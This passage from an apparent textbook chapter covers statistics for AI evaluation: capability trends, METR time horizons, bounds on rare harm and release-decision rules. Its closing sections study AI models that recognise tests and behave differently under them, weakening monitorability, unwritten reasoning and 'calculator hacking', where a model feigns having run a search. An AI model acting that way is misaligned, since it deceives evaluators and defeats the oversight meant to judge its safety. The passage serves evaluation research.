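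Romero-Alvarado's group also looked for effects of propensities on six existing benchmarks that weren't designed around these traits. They trained a classifier to predict which items an AI model would get right, first from ratings of the abilities each item requires and then with propensity ratings added. On benchmarks left out of the training, the added ratings raised the classifier's chance of ranking a success above a failure by 1.9 percentage points, and predictions improved for 10 of 12 AI models. On new items from the same benchmarks, the gain was only 0.15 points and could easily be due to chance. The results suggest that the propensity ratings capture something relevant to ordinary behaviour, but they don't show whether an AI model's estimated propensity is correct.

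Researchers could narrow the gap by training a trait into an AI model instead of prompting for it, though they still wouldn't know the trait's exact level. Some checks on prompted traits don't require knowing that level. For example, researchers can give an AI model the same instruction twice, with a different random half of the items each time. If the 95% intervals are right, the two estimates should differ by more than 1.96 times the standard error of their difference in only about 5% of such pairs. This check would reveal intervals that are too narrow, but not a bias that affects both halves equally.

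## Capability indices and trends over time

Claims about the speed of AI progress compare AI models released years apart, which have rarely been tested on the same questions. GPT-2 would have scored zero on a benchmark hard enough to separate today's models, which would get nearly full marks on one that challenged GPT-2. Evaluators therefore first estimate each model's ability on a scale that spans many benchmarks, then fit a trend to those estimates. A recovery study can simulate data with a known trend and check whether the two steps together recover it.

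### One scale from average scores

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind Epoch AI's capability index. The method applies the two-parameter model to whole benchmarks instead of individual items, and predicts average scores instead of chances of success. A benchmark's discrimination is called its slope. The researchers had 1,324 average scores for 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. They chose values that make the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores small, and fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The ability of frontier models, meaning those that set a record when they came out, rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67.

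Average scores are available for many benchmarks that don't publish results for individual questions, but ability estimates fitted to these averages depend on how the questions are divided into benchmarks. Suppose an AI model scores 80% on a mathematics benchmark and 40% on a coding benchmark, each with 100 questions, a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0. The best-fitting ability predicts 60% on both, so it is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. If the publisher splits the mathematics benchmark into two halves and the model scores 80% on each, the best fit predicts the average of 80, 80 and 40, which is 67%, and the ability rises to 0.69. The model seems to have gained half a year of progress, although its answers are the same. A fit to individual questions would give 0.41 both times, because it counts 120 right answers out of 200 however they are grouped.

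Ho and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but the overall trend is fairly robust to the choice of benchmarks. When they repeated the estimate 100 times, dropping some benchmarks at random each time, 95% of the yearly rates fell between 0.43 and 0.64.

### A planted acceleration

If AI systems start to automate AI research, progress might suddenly speed up. Ho's group used simulated data to find out how soon their method would notice:

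1. True abilities rise by about 0.55 units a year until, for example, the start of 2027, and then two, four or eight times as fast. Each AI model also departs from the trend by a random amount.
2. The difficulties of 30 benchmarks rise at the original rate throughout.
3. Some 600 AI models get random release dates over about ten years, and each takes a random quarter of the benchmarks.
4. The simulation calculates the scores and drops those near 0% or 100%.
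5. The method estimates abilities from the remaining scores and fits a line with one bend to the frontier, estimating the date of the bend as well.
6. It reports an acceleration if the slope after the bend exceeds the slope before it by a chosen factor.

With moderate noise and every AI model accelerating, the method detected a doubling of speed within two to three months, or 10 to 15 new AI models at 60 releases a year. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all AI models accelerated than when only some did (a quarter according to the main text, a tenth according to the appendix).

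The method was much less reliable when the simulated trend was steady. It still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. At this average false alarm rate, an alarm can multiply the odds of a real acceleration by at most 1/0.38, or 2.6. Someone who thought an acceleration had a 20% chance should raise that to no more than 40%. The researchers recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate.

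False alarms also make the detector look faster than it is, because a detector that often fires by chance will sometimes fire early. This might help explain the odd result that the method detected a fourfold acceleration only slightly sooner than a twofold or eightfold one. Another possible reason is that the detector has to wait for new frontier models, however fast they improve.

The simulated data are also tidier than real data. Each simulated AI model has a single ability, while real models specialise. Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Each simulated model is also scored on a random quarter of the benchmarks, while real models are mostly scored on benchmarks from around their own time, so comparisons across years depend on the few scores that link old and new. The simulation also leaves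 out faulty questions, guessing, differences in scaffolds and developers training for particular benchmarks. If any of these changes over time in real data, it can look like a change in the speed of progress.

On the real scores, the method placed a bend in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of 1.95 and just under the researchers' threshold of 2. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a more recent speed-up of similar size. According to the article, the evaluation organisation METR examined Anthropic's internal data and found that progress on the company's benchmark index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR cautioned that the earlier rate may have been unusually low. A recovery study could show how often a steady trend, measured with the same index, would produce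 an interval that excludes 1.

### Difficulty measured in human time

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, is best known for a different scale. It takes each task's difficulty from the time that skilled people need to complete it, and fits this curve to each AI model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the human time for the task and h is the AI model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This is the two-parameter model with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty, except that the slope β varies by AI model instead of by task. As in a measurement layout, the difficulties are already known, so METR can fit each AI model separately. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is 1.2 hours when h is 12 hours and β is 0.6.

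The time horizon scale has a natural unit, but it relies on human time being a good guide to how hard tasks are for AI models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's 228 software tasks and 26 AI models by letting difficulty follow a flexible curve. The curve is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They also found that in 83% of sets of repeated runs, the runs all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. METR's horizons nevertheless match the abilities in their improved model almost perfectly after rescaling (R² = 0.996). METR's plot therefore seems to rank and space AI models well, even where the label in minutes is doubtful.

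Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, worked in the opposite direction: they fitted the two-parameter model to results from several benchmarks without using human times, then compared the estimated difficulties of METR's tasks with how long people take. The logarithm of human time rose roughly linearly with difficulty (R² = 0.81), and each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. They can use this relationship to convert difficulties into hours on benchmarks that nobody has timed. On the hacking benchmark CyBench, 92.3% of predicted times were between half and twice the recorded times, but this excludes tasks that no AI model solved.

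By this measure, the frontier time horizon doubles about every 6 months. METR estimates 7 months for the period since 2019 and about 4 months for recent AI models. The result also depends on whether the line is fitted to predict time from difficulty, as Liu's group did, or difficulty from time, as METR's method in effect does. With an R² of 0.81, the second fit would shorten the doubling time to 6 × 0.81, or about 4.9 months.

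### Four curves through the same results

Moss's *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (February 2026) reanalysed METR's results with a Bayesian two-parameter model. In this model, task difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a task takes a person, but tasks of equal length can differ in difficulty. The ability of AI models follows one of four trends over their release dates. The table gives the average forecast of when AI models will succeed half the time on tasks that take a person a month or 125 years, with the 95% interval for the 125-year tasks.

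| Trend in ability | Growth of the time horizon | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | Faster than exponential | November 2027 | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | Slower or faster than exponential | January 2028 | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | Levels off | Almost never | Almost never |

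All four fit the existing results about equally well. Their scores for predicting left-out data differed by at most about 6 points, too little to choose between them. Moss also tried a trend that becomes infinite on a particular date, and the data barely changed the prior for that date.

METR staff replied that including older results, going back to GPT-2 in 2019, would probably favour the straight line or a slightly faster power law. Moss added those results, and the four trends still fitted about equally well, though none fitted a visible kink in the data well.

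Moss argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long, because the hard tasks of a given length lower the average success rate more than the easy ones raise it. A statistician who works with METR agreed with averaging over all tasks of a given length, but had built a similar Bayesian model whose 80% horizons for recent AI models were about twice METR's. They probably disagree because many of the human times are experts' guesses, which Moss treated as measured times, so errors in the guesses look like variation in difficulty. An evaluator could test which method returns the right horizon by simulating data with known errors and known variation in difficulty. This would not settle the shape of the trend, since the choice of method moves Moss's 125-year forecasts by less than two years.

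Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the time horizons themselves and found that growth had started to slow in June 2025. Such a curve levels off at twice the height it has reached when growth starts to slow. GPT-5 came out two months later with a horizon of about 3 hours, so the ceiling is 6 hours or less if the curve passes near that value. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 was 12 hours. The curve fitted past data better than METR's exponential, but the researchers judged the fit only on the data used to draw it.

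### Errors that bend the trend

An error that multiplies every time horizon by the same factor does not change the shape of the trend, but an error that mainly affects the newest AI models does. METR's March 2026 note on modelling choices shows that many errors mainly affect the newest models, because these models can do most of the tasks and few long tasks remain to constrain estimates of their time horizons.

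| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the 50% horizon of recent AI models |
|---|---|
| Removing an unintended penalty on the slope | Up to 20% lower |
| Other reasonable curves | Up to 35% lower |
| Using only private tasks (Claude Opus 4.6) | 40% lower |
| Correcting for errors in human times | Perhaps 30% lower, but anywhere from 0% to 60% |
| Choice of tasks | Often a factor of 2 either way |

The note also describes a test in which better results lowered the estimate. When METR changed every failure by Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes into a success, the model's estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallow, which raised the predicted success rate on long tasks. Without those failures, the curve was steeper and fell to 50% at a shorter task length.

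The reported interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could therefore be a statistical artefact.

### A recovery test for the shape of the trend

To estimate how often a method picks the right trend, an evaluator could simulate many histories from each of Moss's four trends, fit all four trends to each history, and count how often the true trend scores best. A single history can't provide this rate. The simulation should start from individual runs and use METR's real tasks and release dates. It should include errors in human times, tasks from the same family, correlated runs, and the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found. With 500 histories per trend, the standard error of each rate would be at most about 2.2 percentage points. The evaluator should also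 record how often the 95% interval for a forecast date contains the true date.

A reduced version with two trends can be calculated without simulation. In the first trend, the time horizon doubles 2.8 times a year, or every 4.3 months. In the second, it doubles at that rate in the middle of the data, but the rate rises by 0.54 doublings a year every year, which is roughly what Moss's quadratic forecasts imply. The calculation assumes that the AI models are evenly spaced in time and that their estimated horizons scatter independently around the trend. The evaluator chooses the curved trend if the estimated curvature is more than 1.41 standard errors from zero, which gives the same choice as AIC, a common criterion for choosing between statistical models. If growth is exponential, the evaluator correctly chooses the straight line 84% of the time. The table shows how often the evaluator correctly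 chooses the curved trend when growth is accelerating.

| AI models | Scatter of half a doubling | Scatter of one doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 20 over three years | 64% | 31% |
| 27 over four years | 99% | 65% |

A scatter of half a doubling gives a 95% interval of a factor of 2 either way, so the first row is close to the data Moss had. The trends are hard to tell apart because, over three years, the curved one stays within about 0.4 of a doubling of the best straight line. A 35% error in the newest horizons is 0.6 of a doubling, so it could hide real curvature or make a straight trend look curved. An extra year of data helps tell the trends apart about as much as halving the scatter does.

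There seems to be no published version of the full test. Moss fitted trends only to real results, and METR's note mentions simulations as future work on errors in human times. The closest study is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which fitted eight trends to the early part of four real data series and compared their predictions for the following six months. Three series showed an acceleration. They were best described by one straight line for ordinary AI models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well. A full recovery test should therefore also simulate this single change of pace, which is not among Moss's four trends. If the quadratic often comes out best on such data, it will forecast ever faster growth when the true trend is a new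 straight line.

METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new suite adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Longer tasks should reduce errors for the newest AI models. But Nguyen and Fithian warn that beyond the range of the old tasks, difficulty may rise faster or more slowly with the time humans need, which would bend the measured trend even if ability kept rising in a straight line.

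## Estimates of rare harm and of crossing a threshold

A decision to release an AI model often depends on how frequently it would do harm, but harm can be so rare that a safety test records none. If the n prompts in a test are independent and each has the same chance p of producing harm, the test records no harm with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value of p at which this probability is 5%. Because ln 20 is almost exactly 3, the bound is close to 3/n. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

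With no harm in 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 0.58% on the rate of harm (0.57% without the approximation). If the prompts instead come in 52 groups of ten with an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The 520 prompts then carry about as much information as 274 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 1.1%.

That figure is a first approximation, because the design effect describes the variance of a score, while the bound depends on the chance of seeing no harm. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which draws each group's harm rate from a flexible distribution between 0 and 1. In this example, the model gives a bound of 0.82%. No other distribution of group rates with the same correlation would raise the bound above about 0.9%, so the quick correction is too cautious here.

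The larger problem is that a clean test can't be used to estimate the correlation, because every result is the same. The evaluator has to take a value from earlier results, as Qiu did for software repositories, or assume the worst case, in which all ten prompts in a group always give the same result. The test would then amount to 52 trials, and the bound would be 5.6%.

Evaluators also need to state what they counted. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. That implies a rate between 0.33% and 3.09% per prompt. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. A user receives one response, so the rate per response would be more relevant to deployment.

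### How much a clean result should change someone's mind

Kaur compares two hypotheses: the harm rate is p, or it is a fraction r of p. A clean result is less probable under the higher rate, by the factor

[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ

Multiplying the odds of the higher rate by this likelihood ratio gives the new odds. With 520 prompts, the ratio is 0.073 for rates of 1% and 0.5%, so a clean result cuts the odds almost 14-fold. For 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, so a clean result cuts the odds by only 23%. Cutting the odds by a factor F takes about ln F / (p(1 − r)) prompts. The table shows Kaur's sample sizes for r = 0.5, which match the exact formula.

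| Cut in the odds of the higher rate | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| 10-fold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| 100-fold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The amount by which a clean result must reduce the odds that an AI model is unsafe depends on how harmful a wrong release would be compared with an unnecessary delay. If releasing an unsafe model would do 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary delay, and the model is initially as likely to be safe as unsafe, a clean result must reduce those odds 100-fold to justify release.

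By the same formula, if nobody can run more than 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds that the true rate is the higher one once that rate is below about 0.0014%. At 0.0014%, an AI model that people use a million times a day would still do harm about 14 times a day. The limit is fairly robust to the choice of the lower rate. It only falls to 0.0007% if the lower rate is zero instead of half the higher rate.

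The sample sizes and the limit both assume approximately independent trials, an assumption Kaur states in the theorems. Grouping the trials weakens the evidence, so with groups of ten and the beta-binomial correlation of 0.1, the 14-fold cut for a rate of 1% becomes a 6-fold cut.

Kaur compares two possible harm rates, 1% and a lower one, for a test of 520 prompts. Measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, a clean result (no harms) gives 1.4 times as much evidence for the lower rate as a single observed harm does. A single harm still favours the lower rate because about five harms would be expected at 1% and about three at the lower rate. Kaur notes this, but the abstract presents the comparison as a clean result outweighing a failure, so the claim is easy to misread.

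The limit applies to fixed prompts, and skilled attackers can do better. Suppose an expert campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe AI models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then cuts the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of nine, as much as about 4,400 prompts do at a rate of 0.1%. If the campaign would instead succeed against 85% of acceptable models, its failure cuts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. An evaluator can estimate the success rate against unsafe models by attacking a model known to be unsafe. A campaign counts as one trial however many prompts it includes, because the expert chooses each prompt in light of the previous replies.

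### From robustness to risk in deployment

A latent-trait model uses test results to estimate an underlying trait, then calculates risk from that trait. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, another chapter of its textbook, applies the two-parameter model to attacks. A success means resisting the attack, ability θ is the AI model's robustness, and difficulty b is the attack's strength. The chance of harm from one request is then 1 / (1 + e^(a(θ − b))). The risk in deployment is the average of this chance over the situations that will arise, weighted by how common they are.

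Here is a made-up example for an AI model with θ = 2, where every request has a = 1:

| Kind of request | Strength (b) | Chance of harm | Share of use | Harms per million uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −8 | 0.0045% | 98.9% | 45 |
| Crude attack | −3 | 0.67% | 1.0% | 67 |
| Skilled attack | 1 | 27% | 0.1% | 269 |

The total is 381 harms per million uses, and skilled attacks cause 71% of them. If skilled attacks rose to 1% of use, replacing ordinary requests, the risk would be seven times as high even with the model's robustness unchanged. Applying the curve to the average strength of all requests, instead of averaging the chances of harm, would give 48 harms per million, about one-eighth of the correct total.

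Test prompts rarely match this mix. Kaur compared two safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that benchmark prompts resemble each other about three times as closely as they resemble the queries. Those queries represent ordinary use, so the benchmarks could still be close to real attacks. Without some assumption about how test prompts relate to prompts in deployment, a test that finds no harm puts no upper limit on harm in deployment.

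The judge's errors also matter more when harm is rare. Suppose the true rate is 0.01%, and the judge catches 90% of harmful replies but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. By Stanford AIMS Lab's formula, the measured rate will average 0.109%, eleven times the true one. When the judge flags nothing, it may still have missed harmful replies. If it catches only half of them, the upper bound for 520 prompts doubles from 0.57% to 1.15%.

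### Extrapolating into the tail

An evaluator with no results from rare situations can extend the fitted curve to them, but the estimate then depends on the curve's shape where there is no data. Other S-shaped curves also fit besides the logistic curve. The cumulative normal curve, the running total of a bell curve, stays within 0.01 of the logistic curve if the evaluator first divides the logit (the number that goes into the logistic curve) by 1.702. That is why this constant appears in item response formulas such as Takayama and Shimizu's.

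| Logit | Logistic curve | Normal curve | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 11.9% | 12.0% | 1.0 |
| −3 | 4.7% | 3.9% | 1.2 |
| −5 | 0.67% | 0.17% | 4 |
| −7 | 0.09% | 0.002% | 47 |

For a million uses at a logit of −7, the logistic curve predicts about 910 harms and the other curve about 20. Ordinary test results will hardly ever show which curve is right. Even at the most favourable difficulty, and with everything else known exactly, the evaluator would need about 1,100 independent responses for the gap between the curves to be twice the standard error. At a logit of −7, the evaluator can test the prediction directly: about 3,300 independent prompts with no harmful response would rule out the logistic curve's 0.09% at the 95% level. The extrapolation is least trustworthy where such a test is too expensive.

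An evaluator can detect this problem in a recovery study only by simulating from the normal curve, fitting the logistic one, and comparing the predicted number of harms with the true number. In this example, the predicted risk would be wrong by a factor of 47 even though the fitted abilities would look very accurate.

### Forecasts from small samples

Researchers have tested forecasts of rare behaviour on real AI models by predicting what a large sample will contain and then collecting the sample. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the chance that a given query produces the harmful output, which can be far below 1% but not zero. For a specific output, researchers can calculate this chance from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, without waiting for the model to produce that output.

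The method uses only the ten queries in the test with the highest chance p of drawing a harmful response. It assumes that −ln p for the most dangerous query falls as a power of the number of queries. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries typically has −ln p = 16, a chance of about one in nine million, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has −ln p = 8, about 0.03%. Each tenfold increase in queries halves −ln p, so the forecast is 4 for 10,000 queries and 2 for 100,000. The most dangerous of 100,000 queries would then draw a harmful response about 14% of the time, although a test with one response to each of 1,000 queries would probably find no harmful responses.

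Jones's group generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They based each forecast on 100 to 1,000 queries and checked it on 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared the method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to −ln(−ln p) for all the chances p.

| Forecast | Typical error, tail method | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm from the worst query | 50-fold | 250-fold |
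| Share of queries above a danger threshold | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |

These factors come from the average error on a logarithmic scale. For the worst query, the tail method was within a factor of ten 72% of the time and missed by more than that in the other 28%. Its estimate was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve method. Both methods used the same test results, so the comparison shows on real data how much a wrong assumption about the tail can distort an estimate.

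An attacker can also repeat one query many times. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 98%, as Stanford AIMS Lab calculates. But success rates differ between queries, and some queries almost never work. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) fits a beta-binomial model to a few attempts per query and extrapolates to many. It includes a recovery study with 159 queries and known parameters of 0.4 and 4, which give an average success rate of 9%. Under these parameters, at least one of ten attempts succeeds on 41% of queries, compared with 61% if all queries were equally vulnerable.

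Because the data come from the fitted model, this study can't show whether the beta distribution is right. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a stronger check. It uses roughly 1 to 100 attempts per problem to predict the success rate over as many as 1,000 attempts, then compares the predictions with 10,000 withheld attempts per problem.

All these forecasts assume that the large sample resembles the small one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested OpenAI's forecasts against actual use in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier AI model, had the new model write the next reply, and used graders to measure how often it misbehaved. After release, they applied the same graders to real traffic. Across three releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecast and actual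 rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

That correlation arises partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous release. They were better than that assumption on 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the AI model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

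The team traced most of this 21-fold error to differences between the simulated and real software environments. Without those differences, the largest error for any category would have been about 2.5-fold. An interval based only on the number of conversations would not have accounted for this source of error. The method also can't measure the rarest harms. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

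### Cutoffs set from grouped data

Some safety systems score each reply and raise an alarm if the score is above a cutoff. A developer might choose the cutoff so that 95% of ordinary replies in a sample fall below it. Another sample would give a different cutoff, and therefore a different false alarm rate in use. *The Exceedance Design Effect* proves that, for many independent groups with n replies in total, the variance of the true share below the cutoff is approximately p(1 − p)/n times the design effect, where p is the intended share.

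In this design effect, ρ is the correlation between one reply falling below the cutoff and another reply from the same group doing so. As with the SQuAD scores, the correlation between the scores themselves may not reveal it. Suppose replies come in pairs with scores between 0 and 1. Half of the pairs have identical scores, and the other half have scores that add up to 1, such as 0.95 and 0.05. The scores have zero correlation overall, but at a cutoff of 0.9, ρ is 4/9 and the variance is 44% larger than for independent replies.

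The effective number of items also changes with the cutoff. In an experiment with scores for sentences from news documents, whole documents were drawn until the sample had about 1,000 sentences. With a cutoff at the median, this sample gave as much information as 217 independent sentences. With a cutoff at the 95th percentile, it gave as much as 621, so the share above the cutoff would typically vary between about 3.3% and 6.7%.

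The formula applies only when there are many groups and the target share stays fixed as the sample grows, rather than approaching 0% or 100%. It therefore doesn't justify a cutoff meant to let through one reply in a million. The paper also gives a guarantee for finite samples that needs no estimate of ρ, but it can require a lot of data. To be 95% sure that at least 95% of ordinary replies fall below the cutoff, a developer with 1,000 groups of ten would have to set the cutoff above 98.9% of the sample. With 100 groups of ten, no finite cutoff provides this guarantee.

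### A recovery test for a release decision

Developers act on a rule, such as "release if the upper bound is below 1%", so the most useful recovery test measures how often the rule leads to the wrong decision:

1. Set the highest acceptable rate of harm in deployment, and choose true rates above and below it.
2. Choose how much the rate varies between groups of prompts, and how the test prompts differ from the requests in deployment.
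3. Simulate the test results, including the judge's errors.
4. Apply the whole rule, including any retest after a bad result.
5. Count false clearances (releasing an AI model that is too harmful) and false alarms (holding back an acceptable one).

A small version needs no simulation. The developer runs 520 prompts in 52 groups of ten, calculates the 95% upper bound as if the prompts were independent, and releases the AI model if the bound is below 1%, which allows at most one harmful reply. The table uses the beta-binomial model and a judge that makes no errors. In the third column, the test prompts produce harm half as often as real requests do.

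| Intraclass correlation | False clearance, true rate 1% | Same, with test prompts half as harmful | False alarm, true rate 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 27% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 37% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 59% | 19% |

The rule limits false clearances to the intended maximum of 5% only in the top row, and only when the prompts match deployment. Grouping makes the rule more lenient and slightly reduces false alarms, because harm concentrates in a few groups that the test may miss. A developer who tracked only false alarms would think the grouped test was an improvement.

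If the developer retests an AI model that failed the test once, using new prompts, false clearances rise from 3% to 7% for independent prompts and from 9% to 18% for prompts with a correlation of 0.1.

A rule about an ability threshold needs the same kind of test. Suppose a developer skips extra safeguards if an AI model's estimated ability is at least 1.645 standard errors below the threshold. A model exactly at the threshold should pass by mistake 5% of the time, but it will pass 21% of the time if the reported standard error is half the true one.

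### An AI model that suspects a test

The simulations above treat groups of prompts as independent. But an AI model that suspects it is being tested may change its behaviour on every prompt, and the whole evaluation would then be one group.

Suppose an AI model does no harm when it suspects a test, and otherwise has a harm rate of either 1% or 0.5%. If each of 520 prompts independently has a 50% chance of arousing suspicion, a clean result, meaning no harm on any prompt, cuts the odds that the rate is 1% rather than 0.5% by a factor of 3.7. But if something common to all the prompts, such as the software environment, has a 50% chance of making the model suspect a test throughout, a clean result cuts those odds by only 6%. More prompts hardly help. Even when the alternative to a harmful model is one that never does harm, a clean result can't cut the odds of the harmful model by more than a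 factor of two, because that model would still produce a clean result at least half the time. Kaur makes a similar argument that if all the evidence depends on one decision by the AI model about how to behave under test, that decision limits how much the evidence can reveal.

A single evaluation would not expose such a shift, because a latent-trait model treats it as part of the AI model's ability, as it did with the instructions that person-fit statistics missed. Evaluators therefore look for suspicion in the AI model's written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute found in its pre-release tests that this is becoming harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

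The Chinese news article *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that in 96% of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A model can consider this without believing it or acting on it. The article also reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any steps, could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The best earlier models tested could do this only for problems that would take the student 6 minutes. An AI model that can reason this much without writing might also recognise a test without writing that it has.

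Evaluators know much less about how suspicion of being tested changes a model's behaviour than about how often models are suspicious. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses an audit of Mythos 5.2 in which, by Anthropic's own measure, awareness of the test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts. cheema objects that Anthropic reported almost nothing about the size or direction of the change, so readers can't tell whether to raise or lower the estimated risk.

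An AI model that suspects it is being tested can do worse than it would in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of whether six AI models respect warnings. They did so 10 to 37 percentage points less often in the test than in comparable real use. They mentioned being tested in their reasoning in 57% to 84% of test cases and 5% to 24% of real ones. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. The guesses weren't assigned at random and the test cases only approximately matched the real ones, so other differences may explain part of the gap. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that AI models with better test scores still tended to do better in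 real use. The test may therefore be adequate for ranking AI models even though its rates are wrong.

More realistic tests reduce the problem. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labeled at least 98.9% of conversations from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. For their simulated deployments, this rate and two other measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real traffic. OpenAI warns that inconsistent replies from simulated tools can still reveal the simulation, and that newer AI models detect these inconsistencies more easily.

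A recovery test can simulate an AI model's suspicion that it is being tested by making one random draw per evaluation that changes the harm rate on every prompt. Suppose the AI model suspects a test in half of all evaluations and halves its harm rate when it does. With independent prompts and a true harm rate of 1%, the release rule above then gives false clearances 15% of the time instead of 3%. If the AI model does no harm when it suspects a test, false clearances rise to 52%. The evaluator should also simulate suspicion that raises the harm rate, since the OpenAI study suggests that this happens too.
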